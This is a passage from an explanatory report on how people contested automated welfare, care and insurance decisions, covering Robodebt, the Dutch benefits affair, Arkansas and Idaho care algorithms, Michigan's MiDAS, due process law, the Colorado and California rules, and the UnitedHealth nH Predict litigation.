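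Another 5,286 people dropped out after the quick check turned them down. Some surely had no claim, and those who continued succeeded partly because of the scheme's generous rules of proof, which NRC's sources criticised. But if the people who dropped out had even half the chance of success of those who continued, more than a thousand of them gave up at least €30,000 each.

Winning in court has done little to speed up payment. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times, almost four times in five. The state can owe a penalty for each missed deadline. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. By then parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for additional damage, and the ministry expected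 about 26,000.

The Dutch government wants to finish the benefits redress by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the foundation handling most of the additional claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675.

The affair also harmed people who never had a decision to appeal. Some families broke up under the debts, and authorities took some children away from their parents. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that held the state liable for the harm to one affected parent's children, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The benefit decision had been addressed to the parent, so the children had no decision of their own to contest.

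### Averaging a year's income

The Australian system was much simpler and used a fixed rule, not AI. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The software took the annual income the tax office had on record for a person, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits the person had received.

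Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and truthfully reports no earnings. The tax office's record shows only the total, so the software divides it by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing.

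Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Earnings of $500 would reduce her benefit by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 a fortnight. Over thirteen fortnights this adds up to a debt of $2,600, although she was entitled to all the benefit she received.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Many salaried employees do, but casual workers and people who move between welfare and work do not, so the rule was least accurate for the kind of people it was applied to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Michigan's unemployment agency spread income in a similar way when its software accused people of fraud.

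### Disproving the debt

The department asked the woman to check her income for the year, which it correctly showed as $13,000. If she confirmed the figure without giving a breakdown by fortnight, or did not reply, the software calculated the debt from her average fortnightly income.

To prevent this, she had to show what she had earned in each fortnight. That could mean finding bank statements or payslips from five or six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. Before Robodebt, department staff would normally have asked the employer for this information. Under the scheme, she had to find it herself, and if she didn't, the department treated that as proof of the debt.

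Marek Nowak, the invented loan applicant with another man's unpaid bill in his file, could have found the mistake by reading his record. Reading the record would not have helped the woman in this case, because it contained no mistake. She needed to know that the software had divided by 26, and one sentence in the letter would have been enough to explain this.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department's records contained markers for vulnerable people, which were supposed to exclude some of them from the scheme and get others more help. But staff applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed. So a person who had told the department about a serious illness could still receive the standard demand.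 The department sometimes passed debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to remind debtors what could happen if they didn't pay.

The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, and several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts.

### Wins that stayed private

A person who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, decided in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt and that the department had to show what the person had actually earned. Other members reached the same conclusion. Bill Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the scheme's aftermath, dated the first decisions questioning its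 legal basis to 2016, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

The right to contest worked for the people who appealed. They appealed in time, the reviewer understood the error, and the debt was dropped. But instead of accepting the reasoning or appealing to the tribunal's second tier, the department continued averaging for everyone else.

The Canberra Times explains that not appealing was convenient because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. A second-tier case would have become public, along with anything the tribunal found out about the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

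The department also had a financial reason to continue the scheme. If one debtor in a hundred appeals and wins, and all the debts are of similar size, a department that refunds only the winners keeps 99% of what it has collected, which it would lose by stopping the scheme.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read one of the key decisions. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, which is more manageable than the total suggests. But nobody seems to have had the job of noticing that several tribunal members had rejected the same calculation. A branch that handles each decision as one person's case will miss this pattern, however many staff it has.

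It's also doubtful that ignorance was the main problem, since some staff in the two departments already knew what the tribunal was telling them. Lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind would be unlawful. In early 2015, officials at the Department of Social Services repeatedly said the law needed to change, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not disclose how the scheme would use averaging.

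### The Amato case and the settlements

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, eventually took the question to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued first, in February 2019, but the department dropped her debt, so she had nothing left to sue over. Their second client, Deanna Amato, had lost her tax refund to a debt based on averaged income. The department recalculated her debt, but this time the case continued. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. Later that month it conceded the case, and the court declared by consent that the demand for payment had been unlawful.

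Because the government had conceded, the court never had to hear the full argument. But the result was public, so the government could not treat it as a private matter between the department and one claimant, as it had done with the tribunal's decisions.

A class action on behalf of several hundred thousand people was settled in November 2020, just before the trial. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement's value at $1.2 billion. Most of this was money the government was refunding or no longer trying to collect. Compensation came to $112 million, which would be less than $300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid.

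The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, sat from August 2022 and reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She advised against a new compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex, and recommended raising welfare payments, according to SBS.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle. Several were meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. Two years later, the welfare council ACOSS complained that the government had not carried out all the recommendations, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

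The inquiry's findings about what officials knew also helped the claimants reopen their case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval, which was more than four times the amount of the first settlement. When the claimants settled in 2020, they knew that the debts were unlawful but not how much the departments had known, and they could not have found this out from their own files.

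### What ended the two schemes

Individual appeals did not stop either scheme. In the Netherlands, the Council of State sided with the tax authority. Its rulings were public and the tax authority followed them, so a ruling for a parent in 2013, for example, could have helped many others. In Australia, the reviewers ruled against the department, but their decisions affected only the people who had appealed.

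A remedy for one country would therefore have done little in the other. Publishing judgments more widely would not have helped Dutch parents, because the published judgments were the problem, and a tribunal more willing to rule against the government would not have helped Australians whose tribunal was already ruling correctly.

The Dutch scheme collapsed mainly because of people outside the appeals process. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency, so she could see that the tax authority had treated them as a group. The National Ombudsman criticised that treatment in 2017. From 2018 journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents, and by the time the Council of State changed course in October 2019 the affair was a political scandal. The Council does not appear to have been responding to a new legal argument, although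 it is difficult to know how much the publicity influenced the judges.

The appeals were still of some use. They gave González Pérez the files she compared, and Carney's decisions gave the Australian lawyers a legal argument that several tribunal members had already accepted. But a parent or jobseeker acting alone could have won only her own case. In both countries, bringing the cases together took a lawyer with many similar clients or a publicly funded legal service looking for a test case.

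Publicity was not enough by itself either. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, but it lasted almost three more years. The government gave way when it faced a public court case that it expected to lose. It had earlier ended Masterton's case by dropping her debt. Any agency can avoid a ruling this way at little cost, and an individual claimant who is short of money can rarely refuse. A class action is harder to stop this way because the agency has to settle with everyone. So is a case brought by organisations on grounds of principle, like the one that ended SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020.

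## Defective notices in Arkansas and Michigan

If the Robodebt letters had included one sentence about averaging, many Australians would have seen why their debts were wrong. In the United States, a court can use the due process rule to order a government agency to add such a sentence. In 2016 a woman with Alzheimer's disease won an order like this against Arkansas. The state had to write better letters but could keep the software that had cut her care.

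### How Arkansas allotted care

Arkansas pays caregivers to help elderly and disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Its program, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. It serves about 8,000 people who are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015 a state nurse visited each of them and decided how many hours of help they needed.

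From January 2016, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but software set each person's hours of care. It used Resource Utilization Groups, a fixed flowchart with no machine learning. *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the nonprofit law firm that fought the system, explains how it worked. The nurse scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as using the toilet, from 0 for none to 6 for total dependence, and recorded illnesses and treatments. The software then followed 16 pages of rules to put the person into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group received the same number of hours.

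*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an investigation for The Verge, reports that only about 60 of the answers affected the result. For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a handful of questions reduced their care by dozens of hours a month. On the nurse's scale, that is the difference between "limited" and "extensive" help, and two careful nurses could easily disagree about it. Before 2016, a nurse who was unsure could have chosen a number of hours in between.

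InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the groups, but Arkansas decided how many hours each group received. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot get out of bed without help, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state published nothing on the average size of the cuts. Recipients who later sued said theirs averaged 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Most of the hundred or so people who came to Legal Aid had lost between 20% and 60%, but people with the largest cuts are the most likely to call a lawyer. State officials said, without producing figures, that many recipients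 had gained hours and that the old system had invited favouritism.

### What the letters left out

Recipients could see their new hours but not the reason for them. Legal Aid lawyer Kevin De Liban recalled that when they asked, nurses answered, "It's not me; it's the computer." The director of the responsible division testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

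Of 196 people who appealed, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. The low success rate doesn't prove that the cuts were right. An appellant who doesn't know which answers counted can only tell the hearing officer that the hours are too few, and the officer can't check the software either.

Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, whose weekly hours had fallen from 46 to 35, and Bradley Ledgerwood, whose hours had fallen from 56 to 32. Jacobs had Alzheimer's disease, so her son Louis Welch acted for her. A month later Ledgerwood won his ordinary appeal because the hearing officer found the written explanation inadequate, and winning removed him from the federal case. Welch then dropped his mother's appeal so the lawsuit could continue, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The department later argued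 that she would have won that appeal, and it was probably right.

At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the researcher who had developed the method, whether he could sort Jacobs into a group himself. Fries did so during the hearing. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. The company that ran the software for the state had installed a version that ignored diabetes. Fries estimated that this omission had hurt about 19% of recipients. He did not call the omission an error, because New York uses the same version, but in his report to the state he judged the other version slightly better for Arkansas.

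The software had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, mostly too few. The company accepted the blame. In internal emails that Lecher saw, officials first suggested that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to complain. One official eventually wrote that compensating these people felt like the right thing to do.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice. It ordered the department to explain in plain terms why it was reducing her benefits, to refer specifically to the method, and to be as specific as reasonably practicable about her health conditions. The court rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for allotting care. Jacobs died a week after the judgment, at 90. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the judge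 called the standards claim the core of the case when he halved her lawyers' fees.

The state changed its letters, resumed using the algorithm, and cut Dobbs's hours again. The new letters listed the answers that had changed since the recipient's last assessment. This helps someone whose nurse has wrongly recorded an improvement. It would probably not have helped a person whose cerebral palsy the software had miscoded, because the diagnosis was the same every year. To find that mistake, the person would have needed to see all sixty or so inputs as the software had read them, or to have an expert redo the sorting.

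Fries agreed that most people could not follow the algorithm but saw no problem in this, since his washing machine isn't simple either. Unlike the owner of a washing machine, who can see whether the clothes come out clean, Dobbs could not tell from the cut in her hours whether the software worked, because her hours would have fallen even if it had worked perfectly. De Liban's larger complaint was that the state gave people too little help overall, which even a perfect explanation would not have changed.

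### How the algorithm ended

The algorithm was struck down because of a different kind of notice. An Arkansas agency must announce a new regulation before adopting it so that the public can comment. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients argued in a state court that the department's announcement had not mentioned the new method. A judge barred the department from cutting the seven recipients' hours while the case continued, and in November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The justices accepted that losing care would do irreparable harm and that the seven did not have to finish their individual appeals before going to court.

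On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the method for anyone in the state, including recipients who had never appealed, until it had adopted the rule properly. The department got an emergency rule approved the same week. Griffen suspended that rule and found the department in contempt, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order.

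Griffen's ruling was about how the department had announced the rule, so the department could in principle have announced the same method again. According to De Liban's account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, it did not do so because the legislature told it to drop the system. De Liban's team had spent two years holding workshops, filming clients at home and talking to reporters.

In January 2019 Arkansas switched to another tool, which also runs a nurse's answers through an algorithm. The tool classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, according to De Liban. Three recipients, including Ginger Elder, appealed at once and should have kept their care until a hearing, but the department cut them off for two to three months, which it called a mistake. They alleged that the same thing had happened to at least 30 others. In December 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the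 Eighth Circuit let their case proceed in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), including a claim that one of them had again received an inadequate letter. The state settled for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho used a statistical formula it had built to cut the care budgets of disabled adults. From about 2011, some people lost up to 42% of the money for their care, and the state refused to disclose the formula because it considered it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 in K.W. v. Armstrong.

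The court first blocked the cuts and then rejected the letter that Idaho proposed to send, because recipients could hardly work out why their budgets had fallen and so could not challenge the reduction (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*). Once the lawyers obtained the formula through the lawsuit, they found much worse problems. Idaho had thrown away most of its data as unusable and built the formula on the rest. Eppink (2023), the ACLU's lawyer in the case, told a US Senate committee that the state had never validated some of the inputs and that the formula's creators could not explain some results.

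Idaho also had an appeals process, but Eppink called it meaningless. Hearing officers said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's result. The court noted that many participants had no relative, guardian or paid assistant to help them. In 2016 it ruled the system unconstitutional, and the state agreed to build a better one. Eppink was still litigating the case seven years later.

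Judges elsewhere have rejected similar letters. In Alaska, a letter failed to show how and why an assessment had led to fewer hours, and in North Carolina, people received a score without understanding how the state had reached it. An Illinois letter attributed a cut only to "the individual assessment and the medical documents provided". *Chianne D Final Ruling* (2026), from a class action in Florida, describes people who lost Medicaid because of their income and whose letters did not identify the income the state had used or the limit it had applied. With those two numbers, many of them could check the decision themselves.

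### MiDAS and the unread questions

Michigan's unemployment agency posted its questions for claimants where many would never see them. In October 2013, its new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began to decide fraud cases by itself. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare claimants' reports with employers' reports, and it treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Employers report wages by the quarter and claimants by the week, so the software spread each quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, which had the same effect as Australia's averaging.

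The software then posted a questionnaire to the person's online benefits account and allowed ten days for an answer. If none came, it determined that the person had committed fraud, without requiring an employee to review the case. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years, some dating from 2007. Someone who had found a job in 2009 had no reason to log in to an unemployment account in 2014, and the agency often sent letters to old addresses. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages.

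Michigan demanded the money back, a penalty of four times the amount, and interest. A person flagged by the software for taking $1,500 would owe $7,500 before interest.

Michigan has acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings no human had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. At that point it had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. This 40% is a minimum, because the state had not finished re-examining its cases. ACLU of Michigan (2026) repeats the usual figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused, which is close to the agency's first estimate of how many people the automated findings had affected.

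An early lawsuit ended in a settlement that entitled people to have false findings reversed. One of the lawyers expected this to help more than 35,000 people, including many who had never complained. Compensation took longer. Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action filed in 2015, led to a $20 million settlement that a judge finally approved in January 2024. The class had only about 3,000 members (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), who got back more than they had lost.

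The class was small partly because the Michigan Supreme Court had limited who could sue. Claimants had to notify the court of their claim within six months, and in 2019 the justices held that this period began when the state took the money. People whom the state had found guilty for not answering a questionnaire in time lost their claim against it if they spent those six months trying to find out what had happened.

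In a separate federal case, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, claimants sought to hold individual officials liable. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the claimants had plausibly alleged a violation of a clearly established right to notice and a hearing, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. The decision let the claims continue but awarded no money.

Michigan's health department now uses AI in processing applications for food aid. The ACLU of Michigan says the AI's role in decisions "remains murky" and has requested records about it.

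### The due process test

Lawyers in these cases relied on an argument that the US Supreme Court developed between 1950 and 1976. The first question is whether the person stands to lose something that the Fourteenth Amendment protects as property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Court held that New York City could not end welfare payments without first holding a hearing, because recipients are entitled to the money for as long as they qualify. The same reasoning covers hours of care under Medicaid. The hearing must also suit "the capacities and circumstances" of the people concerned, a point the computer scientist Bellovin stresses in *Contestability*. The government must disclose the evidence it relied on so that recipients can show it is untrue.

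The person also has to hear about the case. In Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank (1950), a bank that managed pooled trust funds had announced a court proceeding about them only in a newspaper. The Supreme Court held that notice must be reasonably calculated, in all the circumstances, to reach those affected and let them object. Newspaper notice was enough for people the bank could not identify, but not for those whose addresses it had. By this standard, posting a question to an unused account looks very weak. Michigan could reply that claimants had opened the accounts themselves, which is a fair argument about someone still drawing benefits but not about someone who stopped in 2009.

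Courts decide how much procedure is necessary, a question Mullane does not settle, by weighing three factors from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976): the importance of what the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost his claim to a hearing before the government ended his disability benefits. The Court thought a later hearing was enough because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and the decision rested mainly on doctors' reports, which the justices considered reliable. Arkansas could have argued similarly that a standard assessment with fixed rules is more reliable than one nurse's opinion.

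The factors lead to a different result for ARChoices. Its recipients are poor by definition and cannot do without the help while they wait. Someone who goes three months without being turned in bed may develop sores that retroactive benefits will not heal.

The risk of error was also high, and a better letter would have reduced it for some kinds of mistake. Relatives could have spotted an answer that the nurse had recorded wrongly, but finding the diabetes omission required an expert. Ethel Jacobs had Alzheimer's disease and could not have used a longer letter herself, though it might have helped her son. Better letters make a correct decision only slightly more likely for people in her condition who have nobody to act for them.

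Arkansas had a legitimate interest in controlling costs, but explaining its cuts would not have cost much. If an hour of care costs $18, a person who loses 11 hours a week, as Jacobs did, loses care worth about $10,300 a year. If careful letters to all 4,000 people with reduced hours cost $20 each, the state would spend $80,000. If the letters helped only 1% of recipients reverse a cut as large as Jacobs's, those 40 people would keep care worth about $412,000 a year. Courts do not make this calculation, and a state trying to save money may count the $412,000 as a loss. But the state estimated that it spent about $18,000 a year on an ARChoices recipient and $50,000 on someone in an institution, so a mistaken cut that forces a person into a nursing home also costs the state money.

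The federal district court applied the same test to the 2019 letters in Elder's case. It observed that a Medicaid recipient probably could not afford a lawyer to interpret the letter, so the letter itself had to be clear.

### What the successful challenges had in common

No single person's objection to a notice changed any of these systems. Ledgerwood objected successfully in June 2016, but the algorithm remained in place. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes this as the normal result in home care, where a person who appeals may get the benefit back but the algorithm stays the same for the next person.

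Lawyers made the largest difference. Legal Aid asked to be paid for about 760 hours of work on the Jacobs case alone, and the court awarded half. Jacobs stood to gain 11 hours of care a week, so no private lawyer could have taken her case for a share of the winnings. Most of Legal Aid's funding came from the federal government.

The lawyers also needed a court to compel disclosure. Idaho's formula and the Arkansas coding errors came to light only because officials, vendors and experts had to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. Requests without a court order are less effective. Osman and colleagues' organisation, Upturn, obtained records about home care software from fewer than half of the 50 states, and the algorithms from only five. Four states refused because the vendors considered the information proprietary.

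Having many clients with the same letter helped De Liban see a pattern that no single client could. He kept a list of absurd results, such as an assessor recording that a person had no foot problems because their feet had been amputated. A careless nurse could explain one such result, but a hundred clients whose hours had all fallen after the same date suggested that something had changed in the system. People with cerebral palsy would have had to compare notes with each other to suspect a coding error, which is difficult for people who rarely leave the house.

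Missouri published a draft of its new eligibility algorithm in 2018, before using it on anybody. Advocates tested the draft and projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. The state revised the algorithm, and far fewer people lost care. Osman and colleagues still think that arguments about accuracy distract from the political question of how much care people should get. They have a point, because the advocates' test could not make the state spend more. But it did protect many people who would otherwise have had to appeal while bedridden.

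### Private decisions in Colorado and California

Due process binds the government, not landlords, banks or employers. Some states are now passing laws that extend notice and human review to private decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before enforcing it. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), was signed on 14 May and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

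The Colorado law avoids the dispute over the word "solely" that dominates Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies whenever the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if a human made the decision. Companies must give notice that they use such software, though a prominent link or sign is enough. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to describe in plain language what they decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the case. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. This defines human review better than the text of Article 22 does, but companies only have to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could plausibly argue that reviewing a decision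 about a €10 phone contract like CK's is not commercially reasonable.

The law has broad exceptions. It does not cover software for fraud prevention, so a private version of MiDAS might fall outside it. It also largely exempts hospitals and health insurers subject to the federal health privacy law. Public benefits are a covered area, but the law's duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency.

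Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so individuals cannot sue under it. Companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for 40% of one full-time position. Ethel Jacobs's lawyers received almost twice that amount for half of their work on one case.

Much depends on the rules that Colorado's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. One comment on a later draft, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, raises the same problem that Arkansas recipients had with their letters. The law lets a refused job applicant ask for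 the categories of data an employer used, and "employment information" would be a valid answer. An applicant who learned that the employer had counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve could check the record and object. Thornhill wants the rules to require reasons of this kind and records of what the human reviewer considered.

California's privacy regulator finalised its own rules in 2025, and businesses that already use automated decision-making must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. People can ask how the software reached a decision about them, and in many cases they can opt out of its use beforehand. Unlike Colorado's law, the rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business can avoid them by having someone review the output who understands it and has the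 authority to change the decision. A rejected applicant may then face the same argument as the Uber drivers about what the reviewer really did. A business can also refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, so someone who does not appeal gets neither an opt-out nor a human review.

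## Denied nursing care in Medicare Advantage

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people, must let patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for care, and must report how often that happens. California's rules, by contrast, let a business choose whether to offer people an appeal to a human. The insurers' reports make it possible to estimate how much an appeal right corrects when few people use it.

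Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, or earlier if they are disabled. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer to cover the person, and about 33 million people were enrolled by 2024. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for some treatments, usually expensive ones such as a stay in a nursing facility. Insurers save money when they refuse treatment, but some of the treatment they refuse is unnecessary, and Congress wanted private insurers to control costs.

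### How nH Predict estimates a stay

An 88-year-old woman who breaks her hip may spend a few days in the hospital and then some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help her walk again. Medicare pays for the facility only while she needs daily skilled care that she cannot practically get elsewhere, and when she arrives, nobody knows how long she will need it.

naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate it. The tool compares her with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days she will need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’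 Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, adds that the tool also estimates how far she will recover, how much therapy and help at home she will need, her risk of returning to hospital, and where similar patients went next.

The estimates come from past patients' data, unlike the hand-written flowchart in Arkansas. The public does not know what kind of model produces them.

An estimate like this can be accurate for a group of patients and still be wrong for an individual. Suppose half of the patients who resemble her were ready to leave within 17 days, and a quarter needed more than 30. Seventeen days would be a sensible forecast for planning, but if the insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, half of them would lose care they still needed. The estimate may also be too short if some earlier patients in the data left only because their insurer stopped paying.

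### What the families allege and what UnitedHealth replies

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, Potter writes. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action in a federal court in Minnesota. The class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023).

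The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The most specific support for this comes from naviHealth's internal documents, which the news site STAT reported on in 2023. According to Potter, the documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, but even then, an employee who let one patient stay an extra week would have needed others to leave earlier than projected.

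UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, follow patients through their stay. They can approve further care but cannot refuse it. If unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge, for example by ordering equipment for her home, and to help set when they will next review whether she still needs to be there.

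That last use matters even if the rest of the company's account is true. A patient with an estimate of 14 days will probably face her first serious review earlier than one with an estimate of 30. An early review does no harm if the physician looks carefully and approves another two weeks. But if physicians mostly accept the recommendations they receive, the estimate largely determines when payment stops, even though a doctor signs every refusal. The fraud flag on Teresa's file raised the same problem. The Amsterdam court in the Uber cases asked what Uber's reviewers had actually done, and similar evidence about the physicians would settle much of the dispute in Minnesota.

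nH Predict may not have played a part in every refusal in the lawsuit. William Hull had a cardiac arrest in June 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it refused him a nursing facility on 24 July and that he was back in hospital four days later. But it refused this care in advance, and it says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for advance refusals in May. If that is correct, his family's complaint is about a human decision.

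### The Lokken case up to September 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Lokken needed more care. Without that promise, the judge might have dismissed every claim.

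The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued the most informative ruling since then, its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, on 9 March 2026. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff concerned. The families do not get the source code or the underlying data. The court expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

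The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that the rate at which UnitedHealth refused care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is better evidence than the complaint's figures because the investigators did not represent the families. It doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, since UnitedHealth handed the whole review process to naviHealth at the same time.

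On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The amendment concerned the "filed-rate" doctrine, which can bar lawsuits that would in effect change a price set with a regulator. The families had opposed it in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) because the company had missed the deadline by more than a year. In October, Georgetown Law listed 49 filings in the case, the last of them another scheduling order from 18 September, and none certifies the class or decides who is right.

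UnitedHealth also argues that the claims fail to the extent that patients did not complete the appeals process. If the court accepts this defence, patients who were too ill to appeal would be unable to rely on the collective case either. UnitedHealth acknowledges that somebody submitted appeals on Lokken's behalf, but they failed. Estates now stand in for five of the eight plaintiffs, including Hull and Carol Clemens, whom the court replaced in July 2026.

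### How many people appeal

According to Potter's summary of the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure is an allegation about the refusals that people challenged, so it doesn't measure errors in the rest. Social media posts have misreported it as a "90% error rate" for the tool.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed insurers' own reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

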